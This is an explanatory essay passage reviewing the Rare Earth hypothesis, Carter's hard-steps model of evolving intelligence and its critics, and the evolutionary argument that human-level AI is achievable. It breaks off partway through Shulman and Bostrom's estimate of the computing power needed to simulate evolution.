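# The Rare Earth hypothesis and whether intelligence is hard to evolve

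## What the Rare Earth hypothesis claims

The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of a civilization having spread through our galaxy, even though the galaxy's age and size leave ample time for one to do so. The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly raised it over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked where everybody was. In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) estimates that a civilization would need between $10^6$ and $10^8$ years to colonize the galaxy. The Earth is about $4.5 \times 10^9$ years old, roughly 45 times the upper estimate, and the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is nearly two billion years older.

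The Rare Earth hypothesis is the claim that complex life is rare because it needs an improbable combination of astronomical and geological conditions, though microbes may be common. Its best-known form comes from *Rare Earth* (2000), by the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee of the University of Washington. They readily accept that microbes could be widespread, since bacteria live in even the harshest habitats on Earth. By complex life they mean animals and their equivalents, and they do not estimate how often animals go on to build radio telescopes.

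They were arguing against the view, which Carl Sagan did much to popularize, that the Earth is a typical planet of a typical star and therefore has a typical history. An observation selection effect weakens that inference. This is a bias in evidence that arises because nobody can observe a situation with no observers in it. Someone who asks bus passengers how full their buses are will never hear about an empty bus, however many are running. In the same way, every species that wonders about its planet lives on one that could produce it, whether one planet in three produces such a species or only one in a galaxy does.

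### The conditions

Ward and Brownlee's list starts with a star's place in the galaxy. Near the centre, where stars are crowded together, supernovae and other sources of radiation can sterilize planets. Far from the centre, the heavier elements that form rocky planets are too scarce. The star must also shine steadily for billions of years, because animals took that long to appear on Earth, and this rules out stars much heavier than the Sun. The star can't be very dim either, because a planet close enough to stay warm will probably end up with one side always facing it.

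The planet needs enough mass to hold an atmosphere and oceans, and enough internal heat to keep its rock moving. A large moon steadies the tilt of its axis, which keeps the seasons mild. A giant neighbour like Jupiter deflects comets and asteroids that would otherwise strike it. Plate tectonics, the slow movement of the slabs that make up the Earth's outer shell, builds continents and cycles carbon between the air and the interior, which regulates the planet's temperature. There must also be few mass extinctions, because animals tolerate a much narrower range of conditions than bacteria do, and a bad enough catastrophe could kill every animal.

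Complex life is also limited in time. In an interview for Astronomy's *Rare Earth hypothesis* (2022), Brownlee estimated that Earth will have air fit for both plants and animals for only 10 or 20 per cent of its 12-billion-year life, so a visitor arriving at a random time would probably find no visible life.

### The equation

Ward and Brownlee wrote the argument as a product, on the pattern of the Drake equation, Frank Drake's 1961 formula for the number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy:

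$$N = N^* \cdot n_e \cdot f_g \cdot f_p \cdot f_{pm} \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot f_l \cdot f_m \cdot f_j \cdot f_{me}$$

Here $N$ is the number of planets in the Milky Way that have complex life at a given time, and the factors are:

- $N^*$, the number of stars in the Milky Way;
- $n_e$, the average number of planets in a star's habitable zone, the band of orbits in which water can stay liquid on the surface;
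- $f_g$, the fraction of stars in the favourable part of the galaxy;
- $f_p$, the fraction of stars with planets;
- $f_{pm}$, the fraction of planets that are rocky;
- $f_i$, the fraction of habitable planets on which microbes arise;
- $f_c$, the fraction of those on which complex life evolves;
- $f_l$, the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which complex life is present;
- $f_m$, the fraction of planets with a large moon;
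- $f_j$, the fraction of planetary systems with a Jupiter-like giant;
- $f_{me}$, the fraction of planets with few enough mass extinctions.

Plate tectonics has a chapter in the book but no separate factor, so it must be included in $f_c$. Ward and Brownlee did not calculate $N$, because several values are guesswork.

That restraint was wise. Starting with $10^{11}$ stars, 10 planets remain if each of the other ten factors is 0.1, and about $10^8$ remain if each is 0.5. Nobody can at present tell 0.1 from 0.5 for a quantity like $f_c$, and a fivefold uncertainty in each factor makes the answer uncertain by a factor of nearly ten million.

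The deeper problem is treating the factors as independent and necessary. Two fractions can be multiplied only if the second is the fraction among planets that already meet the first condition. If two conditions each hold on a tenth of planets, and always on the same tenth, then a tenth of planets meet both, not a hundredth. Ward and Brownlee themselves link several conditions. They suggest that the impact that formed the Moon also set off plate tectonics, and the same impact may have delivered much of the Earth's water. Heavy elements are also counted twice, through the star's place in the galaxy and through the fraction of planets that are rocky.

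The result depends just as much on whether each condition is necessary. Removing an unnecessary factor of 0.1 raises the answer tenfold. If any one of three independent arrangements would keep a climate stable, and each occurs on a tenth of planets, then 27 per cent of planets have at least one. The form of the equation doesn't allow for such substitutes, and each added condition can only make the Earth look rarer.

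### How the conditions have fared

Ramses Ramirez reviewed each of the book's conditions in *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'* (2020). The estimated share of stars with planets has changed the most, and the change weakens the book's argument. In 2000 Ward and Brownlee could argue that only 5 or 6 per cent of stars had planets, most of them scorching giants that orbit close to their stars. Astronomers now think that nearly all stars have planets, largely because of the Kepler space telescope, which detected planets by the small dips in a star's light as they crossed in front of it.

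*Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of conflicting estimates of how common Earth-sized planets are in the habitable zones of Sun-like stars. The Kepler team's final analysis gives 0.37 to 0.60 such planets per star with a conservative definition of the zone, and 0.58 to 0.88 with a generous one. Ramirez, relying on an older analysis, gave about 9 per cent. Such a spread is unsurprising because the data are limited. The Kepler team accepted a planet only after it had crossed its star three times, so its catalogues stop at orbits of 710 days, and much of the habitable zone around the hotter Sun-like stars lies beyond that. The estimates also depend on the minimum planet size. In one study, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 Earth radii more than doubled the result. Even the low estimates imply billions of such planets in the galaxy.

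A planet in the habitable zone may still be unsuitable for animals. The usual outer boundary, about 1.67 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, assumes that several atmospheres of carbon dioxide keep a distant planet warm. Ramirez calculates that many land animals could tolerate only about a tenth of one atmosphere, and puts the outer boundary for complex life at 1.31 times the Earth's distance. This roughly halves the zone's width and lowers an optimist's estimate by a factor of two, which is a small change in this equation.

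Recent modelling supports the book's claims about the galaxy. In *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (2025), the number of stars with habitable planets peaks at 8 kiloparsecs from the centre, close to the Sun's distance, while supernovae leave none at 4 kiloparsecs. But the favourable ring is still enormous, and Ramirez points out that millions of stars share the Sun's neighbourhood.

The type of star probably matters more, because the smallest stars, the M dwarfs, are also the most numerous. They are much brighter when young than later, which can dry out a planet early in its history. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope suggest that the three innermost planets of one M dwarf, TRAPPIST-1, have no substantial atmosphere. Scherf, Lammer and Sproß (2023), in *The host star as a crucial factor*, also find several problems with M dwarfs and think stars of about 0.8 solar masses are more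 promising. Ward and Brownlee's exclusion of heavier stars looks less secure, because it assumes that animals everywhere need the 3.5 to 4 billion years they needed on Earth, which is a single case.

The argument that the Moon stabilizes the Earth's tilt has held up fairly well. The tilt now varies between about 22 and 24.5 degrees. In early simulations of an Earth without the Moon, it varied between 0 and 85 degrees. Later simulations reduced the swing to about 50 degrees, which Ramirez still considers catastrophic for complex life. A much thicker atmosphere could reduce the effect by spreading heat around the planet, but animals like ours could not breathe a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere. Nobody knows how many rocky planets have a moon like ours.

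The original calculation estimated that Jupiter cuts the rate of large impacts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Later studies have cast doubt on this protection, and a giant planet can also throw debris inwards. Impacts may also not be the main danger. Spohn, Roberge and colleagues (2026), in *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, attribute most mass extinctions of the past 540 million years to huge volcanic eruptions, and no neighbouring planet protects against those. Fewer extinctions may not always be better, either, and Spohn and colleagues wonder whether humans would exist if the dinosaurs had survived. They are also less convinced than Ramirez that the Earth's magnetic field matters, since spacecraft have measured similar rates of atmospheric loss from planets with very different fields.

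#### Plates, continents and air

Stern and Gerya (2024) argue in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* that an unbroken lid of rock covered the Earth from 1.6 to 1.0 billion years ago, and that moving plates replaced it between 1.0 and 0.54 billion years ago, the period in which animals appeared. On their account, colliding plates raised mountains, and erosion washed phosphorus and iron from them into the sea. Marine life flourished, more dead organic matter was buried under sediment, and oxygen built up in the air. Moving continents also kept making and destroying habitats, which speeds up the formation of species.

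They then use this history to estimate two probabilities. They calculate that an Earth-sized planet can have both dry land and lasting plate tectonics only if its surface holds between 0.3 and 1.2 times the Earth's present water. Planets may form with anything from almost no water to more than half water by mass. Dividing the tolerable range by the possible range gives a probability of 0.0002 to 0.01 that a planet has a suitable amount. They put the probability of plate tectonics lasting at least 500 million years below 0.17, because perhaps a third of stars have the right composition and about half of rocky planets are large enough. The product of the two probabilities is at most 0.002 and may be below 0.00003.

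Both fractions are uncertain. Dividing one range by another treats every water content as equally likely, although Stern and Gerya also checked the result against simulated planets around M dwarfs and got 0.0006 to 0.0022. They deliberately set a cautious ceiling of 1.2 oceans. In a model they cite, some land stays dry until the planet has two or three oceans' worth of water, which would double or triple the tolerable range.

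Geologists also disagree about when plate tectonics began. Many think it was more than 2.5 billion years ago, and if they are right, plates moved for well over a billion years before animals appeared. Spohn and colleagues think the date matters less than the exchange of material between the surface and the interior, which softer, earlier kinds of tectonics probably also provided. They estimate the chance of a favourable balance of land and water at a few per cent, which is from several times to more than a hundred times Stern and Gerya's figure.

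A third group, Lammer, Scherf and Sproß (2025), starts from the atmosphere. *Eta Earth Revisited I* defines an Earth-like habitat as a rocky planet, in the habitable zone for complex life, whose air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen with a little carbon dioxide. It then derives a formula for the maximum number of such planets in the galaxy. The companion paper, *Eta Earth Revisited II* (2025), applies the formula using only the requirements scientists can already quantify, such as the masses, ages and positions of stars and the stability of an Earth-like atmosphere under their radiation. The result is a maximum because any further requirement would lower the count.

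Spohn and colleagues report that 0.5 to 2 per cent of stars could host a planet with such an atmosphere, and that about one in 10,000 of those planets would have it. That would leave about $10^5$ such planets in the galaxy. Allowing for land and water as well, they estimate the odds of an Earth-like biosphere at about 1 in $10^8$. If those odds are per star, the Milky Way has about a thousand such biospheres.

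Oxygen is awkward to count as a planetary condition because photosynthetic microbes put it in the air, so a planet with oxygen-rich air is already one where life has taken a particular course. But oxygen is also one of the few items on the list that astronomers may soon be able to check. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory should be able to detect oxygen and ozone on an Earth-like planet orbiting a Sun-like star, and Spohn and colleagues expect that to be easier than confirming an ocean.

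Since 2000, the case for rarity has come to depend on water, tectonics and air, because it can no longer rest on a shortage of planets in the right orbits. The estimates for these three factors are the newest and least tested. Ramirez concluded that complex life might well be rare, but that the evidence leaves room for doubt. His doctoral supervisor, James Kasting, assessed *Rare Earth* soon after it was published and thought complex life might be common.

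Animals could be rare within a galaxy and still exist on many planets across the universe. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, estimate that the observable universe contains about $10^{18}$ habitable Earths. If only one in a trillion had animals, that would still be a million planets, most of them much too far away for us to notice.

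### Other routes to complex life

All these estimates measure how rare the Earth's circumstances are. Critics reply that this is the wrong quantity to measure, because the Earth's route to complex life may not be the only one. Every planet is peculiar in some way, and multiplying the probabilities of all its peculiarities will always give a tiny number.

Ward and Brownlee chose the features on their list after seeing which planet had animals, and this weakens the evidence those features provide. Suppose that one rocky planet in a hundred has a large moon. If moons make no difference to life, about 1 per cent of inhabited planets should have one; if life requires a moon, all of them should. Taken alone, the Earth's moon therefore favours the requirement by a hundred to one. But someone who checks the Earth for a hundred unrelated features, each present on 1 per cent of planets, should expect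 to find one of them by luck. Nobody has a second inhabited planet on which to test the list.

One reply from defenders comes from Spohn and colleagues, who grant that the search may be too fixed on life as we know it, but ask how anyone could design a search for life completely unlike it. That is a sensible reason to point telescopes at Earth-like planets, but it doesn't show that other planets are lifeless.

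The better reply appeals to chemistry. Ward told Astronomy that animals that move and think quickly must have a lot of oxygen wherever they live. This has some force, because the energy an organism can get from food depends on chemical reactions that are the same everywhere. Limits on carbon dioxide have some similar support from the way gases dissolve in fats, although Lammer and colleagues state that they are assuming alien animals would share these limits. No comparable argument exists for a large moon or a giant neighbouring planet. Those conditions are based on what happened to suit the Earth, and another planet might do without them or get the same benefit in another way. The case for continents falls somewhere in between. *Water Versus Land on Temperate Rocky Planets* cites work suggesting that the great transitions in the history of life would be orders of magnitude less likely on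 a world that was all land or all ocean, but those are the transitions that happened on Earth.

The same review suggests that the balance of land and water could limit simple life too, which is a difficulty for Ward and Brownlee's concession about microbes. Life would have needed land if it began in pools that repeatedly dried out and refilled, or an ocean if it began at vents on the sea floor.

### Rare planets and difficult evolution

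Writers on this subject often conflate the claim that suitable planets are rare with the claim that intelligence is unlikely to evolve on a suitable planet. The expected number of intelligent species is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the chance that intelligence evolves on each. A galaxy with 100,000 suitable planets and a chance of one in 100,000 should have produced about one such species, and so should a galaxy with ten suitable planets and a chance of one in ten. We therefore can't tell which kind of galaxy we live in just from seeing no other intelligent species.

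Stern and Gerya's calculation shows how easily the claims merge. The Drake equation has a factor for the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence and civilization evolve, and they replace it with the product of their two geological fractions. In their calculation, intelligence therefore evolves wherever continents, oceans and plate tectonics last long enough, even though they say elsewhere in the paper that these conditions need not lead to it. Spohn and colleagues are more careful, and say that their figure of 1 in $10^8$ leaves out the chance of technological intelligence. In Ward and Brownlee's equation, the single factor $f_c$ covers both a planet's geology and whatever luck it takes to get from bacteria to animals, and the equation has no factor for intelligence.

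The two claims also need different evidence. Better telescopes can show how many planets have oceans or oxygen, but not how often evolution on such planets produces a mind like ours. A planet might meet every condition listed in the book and still never produce such a mind, if evolution requires steps that usually take longer than the planet stays habitable.

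## Carter's hard-steps model and its critics

Intelligent life appeared on Earth about 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, and the brightening Sun will probably end complex life here in roughly another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing tells us how unlikely intelligence is. His argument compares three lengths of time:

- $t_i$, the time evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers on a planet like the Earth if the planet stayed habitable indefinitely;
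- $t_e$, the time it took here;
- $T$, the habitable window, meaning the total time during which the planet can support such life.

Carter originally took $T$ to be the 10 billion years for which the Sun burns hydrogen, so $t_e$ was about half of $T$.

### The argument by elimination

Carter's main premise is that $t_i$ and $T$ are unrelated. Mutation and natural selection set $t_i$, while nuclear reactions in the Sun set $T$. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) quotes the claim that the two processes "have nothing directly to do with each other" and then disputes it. If Carter was right, $t_i$ could be almost anything, and there are three cases to consider.

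Suppose $t_i$ is much shorter than $T$. If evolution typically took 50 million years to produce observers, for example, we should find ourselves on a very young Earth. Carter rejected this case because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why we should have arrived so late.

If $t_i$ is instead about equal to $T$, our late arrival is no surprise, but the match between the two times is a coincidence. If $t_i$ could lie anywhere across twenty powers of ten, each equally likely, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of falling within a factor of two of $T$. Carter thought this case implausible and would have reconsidered it only if evidence ruled out the other two.

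That leaves $t_i$ much longer than $T$, so most planets run out of time before producing any observers. On the few that succeed, observers must evolve within the time available, but they are not especially likely to evolve early. They will usually find, as we do, that their evolution took a substantial fraction of that time. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is unlikely to evolve on any given planet, even one suitable for life.

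Carter's argument is based only on the planets that end up with observers and ignores how many don't. This way of reasoning is disputed, but his rejection of the first case, in which intelligence usually evolves quickly, is easier to attack because it doesn't hold if anything delayed evolution.

### Counting the steps

Carter explained the improbability by supposing that evolution must pass through one or more hard steps, developments whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on how much time is available. Carter's example is rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

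Suppose that a step happens at a constant rate $\lambda$ once the previous step is complete. The chance that it has happened after a time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that number is small. For $n$ hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is approximately

$$P(t) \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, t^n}{n!}$$

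With two steps, doubling the time quadruples the chance of success; with four, it multiplies the chance by sixteen. Among the planets that finish within the window, the fraction that have finished by time $t$ is $P(t)/P(T)$, or

$$F(t) = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The average finishing time on those planets is $nT/(n+1)$, so the average time left over is $T/(n+1)$.

The timing of our arrival can suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were, because the steps' rates cancel out. On planets where intelligence evolves, a step would tend to happen at nearly the same time whether its chance of happening while the planet was habitable was one in ten or one in a trillion.

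The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. A burglar has one hour to open five locks in sequence by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar nearly always fails. In the rare successes, the two easy locks take about their usual times, the third takes an average of 0.20 hours, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, with another 0.24 hours left at the end. The last two take equally long, even though one is ten times harder, because a 100-hour lock that opens within the hour is about as likely to open in one minute as in any other.

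On current estimates, the Earth's window is about 5.6 billion years, with 1.1 billion left. Setting $5.6/(n+1)$ equal to 1.1 gives a loose estimate of $n \approx 4$. Hanson calculates that with seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent of successful planets would finish as early as the Earth did, which matches the formula's $(4.5/5.6)^7 \approx 0.216$. With a single hard step, about 20 per cent would finish as late as we did or later. Neither percentage is small enough to rule out one hard step or seven.

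The estimate also depends on climate models. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) recalls that he first allowed only one or two hard steps, because the Earth seemed to have about 5 billion years left and three or more steps would have put our expected arrival too close to the end. Later models lowered the estimate of the remaining time to about a billion years, and Carter raised the number of steps to five or six. Some recent work puts the remaining time at 1.8 billion years, which would lower the best fit to between two and three steps.

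### The candidates

Mills and colleagues surveyed the steps that various writers have proposed. The five most popular, with approximate dates, are:

- the origin of life, at least 3.7 billion years ago and perhaps 4.2 billion;
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which began by about 2.4 billion years ago and possibly much earlier;
- complex cells, or eukaryotes, which have a nucleus and other internal structures, between 1.9 and 1.6 billion years ago;
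- animals, about 0.6 billion years ago;
- *Homo sapiens*, about 200,000 years ago.

Each of these seems to have happened only once, which is the usual reason for thinking it improbable. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 separate times, so nobody counts them as a hard step.

Hard steps should also be spread fairly evenly through the window, with an average gap of $T/(n+1)$. The gaps between these five average 0.84 billion years, which supports the model only weakly. With five hard steps, the model predicts gaps that typically differ from their average by about 85 per cent. The actual gaps differ by only 25 to 50 per cent, so they are more regular than the model requires, and there are too few of them to prove much. Writers have also had some freedom in choosing which steps to count. Carter's six-step version includes the origin of sex, and other writers leave out animals because multicellular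 life arose many times.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the number of steps at four (life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and used their dates to estimate how long each typically takes, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and estimating their number. They corrected for the fact that nobody could observe a history in which the steps came too late. Before considering the dates, they gave equal weight to every power of ten for each waiting time, from the few minutes in which bacteria can divide up to immensely long times. They found that the typical times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

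The first half of that result is better supported than the second. Complex cells took more than a billion years to appear after life began, which is strong evidence against a typical waiting time of a few thousand years. But once the assumed waiting times are much longer than the window, the probability of the observed dates approaches a constant, for the same reason that the rates cancelled in Carter's formula. We therefore can't use the dates to distinguish a wait of a hundred billion years from one of $10^{100}$, and the weight given to very long waits depends on the weight they had at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue for including them because a step might need a particular combination of many parts. If each of $N$ parts can take two forms, the rate of hitting the right combination by chance falls as $2^{-N}$. Natural selection avoids such odds whenever the intermediate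 stages are useful, and nobody knows how often they were.

### Did life start too early to be hard?

If life's origin were the first of five hard steps, we would expect it to have taken about 0.9 billion years. It seems to have taken much less, so many people have inferred that life starts easily wherever conditions allow.

The inference ignores a selection effect. If intelligence usually needs almost 4 billion years after life begins, then only planets where life began early will have anyone on them to notice. The astronomer David Kipping (2025) allows for this in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* and still finds that the early start favours a quick origin. The odds in favour of quick over slow are at least

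$$\frac{T}{2t_L}$$

where $t_L$ is the time between the first oceans, 4.4 billion years ago, and the first evidence of life. The reasoning behind the formula is fairly simple. If life starts quickly, it will almost certainly have begun within $t_L$. If life and intelligence are both slow, life will have begun that early on a fraction $2t_L/T$ of the planets that end up with observers. The 2 is the selection effect, which doubles the chance of an early start.

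Microfossils 3.7 billion years old give odds of about 4 to 1 in favor of a quick origin of life, and chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago give about 9 to 1. A 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of everything now alive to 4.2 billion years ago. With $T = 5.3$ and $t_L = 0.204$, this raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians often call strong evidence. Kipping warns that the new date may not survive scrutiny, and that a quick origin under Earth-like conditions doesn't make life common if such conditions are rare.

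Kipping's formula also treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single process. If four hard steps followed the origin of life, the 2 in the formula becomes roughly a 5, because more of the window must be left for the later steps. The odds then fall to about 5 to 1, so someone who already believes in several hard steps has less reason to think that life was easy. Odds of 13 to 1 would also not be enough to convince someone who began by thinking a slow origin a hundred times more likely. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) likewise concludes that the early start is compatible with life being rare.

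Carter suggested another way that life's origin could still count as a hard step. Life might have begun on Mars, where conditions may have become suitable earlier, and reached the Earth on meteorites. He hesitated between five steps and six because the sixth would have happened on Mars. Kipping calculates that a Martian origin would still leave odds of at least 9 to 1 in favour of a quick start, so the extra time does little to support the idea that life's origin was a hard step.

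### The case that nothing was hard

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list what would overturn their conclusion: different starting assumptions, earlier dates, evidence that a step happened more than once, or another explanation of why the steps took so long. Mills and colleagues suggest that some steps may have happened more than once and that something else may explain the delay.

One criticism of Carter's model is that a step that seems unique may have happened several times, with only one set of descendants surviving. Plants and algae photosynthesize using chloroplasts, which descend from a bacterium that a larger cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic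 species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the *Paulinella* group had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

The *Paulinella* example shows how easily a repeated event could look unique, but not that any of the five candidates was repeated. Acquiring a chloroplast isn't one of the five, and *Paulinella* was already a complex cell when it acquired its own. Mills and colleagues cite a suggestion that some puzzling fossils from before the age of animals came from separate fusions of simple cells. That would be a second origin of something like a eukaryote, but nobody has confirmed one.

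A step can also be unique because its first occurrence prevented a second. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to evolve the same chemistry. Life may also have removed the conditions it needed to begin, since the oxygen it later produced would destroy the molecules from which new life might form. Bacteria have evolved two ways of getting energy from light, and Mills and colleagues cite modelling that suggests both survive because each does best where the other does badly, and that each keeps out newcomers of its own type.

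If the first occurrence of an event blocks later ones, that weakens the usual argument that a unique event must be improbable. But it gives no reason to think the event was likely, because the blocking would happen whether the first occurrence took only a million years or was a fluke. It also can't explain the long wait before the first occurrence.

#### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues attribute the wait to the state of the planet. For roughly the first half of its history, the Earth had almost no oxygen in its air. Oxygen became a lasting part of the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, stayed well below its present level for a very long time, and reached about that level only 420 to 400 million years ago. The highest settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently. An open fire needs about 88 per cent.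 The air therefore had too little oxygen for humans for about 91 per cent of the Earth's history so far. On this view, we arrived late because the planet became fit for us late, a kind of explanation Carter found hard to think of.

The explanation works better for some steps than for others. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, and the air probably had too little for them during the first 52 per cent of the Earth's history. But some estimates suggest there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before any appear in the fossil record. Oxygen can't explain the timing of life or of photosynthesis, since both came before it. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early oceans may have been too hot for photosynthetic bacteria, but acknowledge that many climate models give much lower temperatures.

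If the human window opened only 400 million years ago and will stay open for another 1.1 billion, about 27 per cent of it has passed. That timing is compatible with one hard step since the window opened, but also with none. If the oxygen account is correct, our late arrival is therefore much weaker evidence for hard steps than it seemed.

Carter had considered a similar objection in 2007. He answered that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may itself have depended on hard steps, such as the evolution of photosynthesis and of organisms whose carbon was buried with their remains. Mills and colleagues reply that, once photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen may have required only time. Several models support this view, although their estimates of the time required range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years.

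Their account also involves a coincidence. If planets typically take about 4 billion years to build up enough oxygen, and their stars keep them habitable for 5 or 6 billion, then two apparently unrelated times are similar, as in the second of Carter's cases. Mills and colleagues point out that oxygen might rise faster on some planets and never on others. The typical time then need not be close to the star's lifetime, but if fast planets are common, it is odd that we live on a slow one.

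Besides oxygen, a possible cause of delay is that frequent catastrophes kept setting evolution back. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall examine this proposal in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*.

Mills and colleagues don't claim that they have falsified the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. They accept that there may have been geological hard steps. If oxygen was unlikely to rise in the time available, Carter's conclusion would still hold even if every biological step was easy. A planet's mass, composition and orbit might instead matter as what Hanson, in *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, calls a "try-once" step, which succeeds or fails at the start, with no second chance. Many of Ward and Brownlee's conditions are try-once steps. They could make intelligence extremely rare without affecting when it appears, so Carter's method could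 never detect them.

### What other planets' air could show

Astronomers may be able to test some of this by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues set out what each possibility predicts:

| If this is true | Earth-like planets should show |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is a hard step | Few signs of life of any kind |
| Life is easy, but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard | Many atmospheres like that of the early Earth, with life but little oxygen, and few or none rich in oxygen |
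| There are no hard steps | All the stages of the Earth's atmosphere, depending on the planet's age, and signs of technology on planets that are old enough |

Carter accepted a similar test. Finding that photosynthetic life is common would be decisive evidence against the five-step and six-step versions of his model, which both treat such life as hard to evolve. It would not rule out a two-step version, in which only complex cells and intelligence are hard to evolve.

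The test is hard to extend to steps after the rise of oxygen. An oxygen-rich planet might have forests and cities or nothing larger than a microbe, so finding air like ours would not rule out that the last three candidates are all hard. Signs of technology would be decisive, but failing to find them would mean little until astronomers had searched many old planets thoroughly.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect the planets of M dwarfs to be uninhabitable. These small stars last far longer than the Sun, and the chance of completing $n$ hard steps grows as $t^n$, where $t$ is the time available. With four steps, a window ten times as long makes success 10,000 times as likely. If M dwarfs had habitable planets, nearly all observers should live around them, but we orbit the Sun.

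### Two thresholds in place of five

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) defend the idea of hard steps but shorten the list. They argue that two steps matter most, the genetic code and symbolic language. Carter named a similar pair in 1983, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

They argue that the genetic code and language share a circular dependence. The genetic code matches three-letter sequences in DNA or RNA to the amino acids that make up proteins. A cell needs elaborate machinery to do this matching, but it can't build the machinery without reading instructions written in the same code. Similarly, a word means something only to listeners who already share the convention, but they learn the convention through use. In both cases the code and its interpreter have to develop together.

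Prokopenko and colleagues analyse this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one of their models, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who tries alone gets nothing. Either can catch a hare alone. Both do best by hunting the stag, but the hare is the safer choice unless they trust each other. Early speakers would have faced this problem while also lacking a shared set of words. Better communication makes cooperation more rewarding, and successful cooperation stabilizes the words, but if either fails, the other can fail too.

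In such models a population may approach a saddle point, a state that attracts it from some directions and repels it in others. The population is like a ball rolling along a narrow ridge towards a mountain pass, where a small push to either side sends it down the slope. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths gets past the saddle point, and that lineages on other paths settle into stable ways of life without the new code.

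This difficulty differs from Carter's. Each of his hard steps has a constant chance of happening over time, so the steps tend to be spread through the available time. Here, a population must get through the step before it settles into some other arrangement, so it will do so early or not at all. The genetic code could then have been both extremely unlikely and very quick to appear, and life's early start would tell us little about how easy it was for life to begin. This also makes the conjecture hard to test, because neither an early date nor a late one would count against it.

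The proposal by Prokopenko and colleagues remains a conjecture. They say that their analysis doesn't simulate in detail how either threshold was crossed, and they warn that what looks essential in human history may be an accident of the only history we know. A saddle point means that a process is unstable, but the chance of getting past it depends on how narrow the path is and how many populations approach it, and they estimate neither. They interpret the increasingly structured communication found in birds and whales as a sign that many lineages approach the language threshold without crossing it. But the same evidence would fit a threshold that isn't especially hard to cross, and that other species would have crossed given more time.

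## What human evolution shows about the difficulty of AI

Many writers on AI have made what is called the evolutionary argument for AI. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and in much less time. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976 by comparing AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the various kinds of intelligent animal should give us similar confidence about intelligent machines.

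The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, we can do it before long, by which he meant within centuries. He acknowledged that a critic might say evolution had needed an enormous amount of luck. Evolution did need that much luck if Carter was right about hard steps.

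### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, take the critic's reply seriously and split the argument in two. The argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
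4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on how good engineers are at finding new solutions, which we can't learn from evolution. Too much confidence in engineers would also make the argument pointless, because we would then expect them to solve even problems that are too hard for evolution.

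The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the relevant work of natural selection using genetic algorithms. These are programs that copy candidate solutions, vary them at random and keep the best. If the claim is true, engineers could produce intelligence without understanding it.

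#### The computing estimate

To find out how fast such a computer would have to be, Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. They allow $10^{19}$ insects with $10^5$ neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, which makes $10^{24}$. They add a factor of ten for all other animals. Humans hardly matter, since before farming they had fewer than $10^{18}$ neurons between them. Running a billion years of evolution in one year then requires

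$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c$$

floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where $c$ is the number needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The answer depends on how detailed the simulation must be:

| Model of the neuron | $c$ | FLOPS required |
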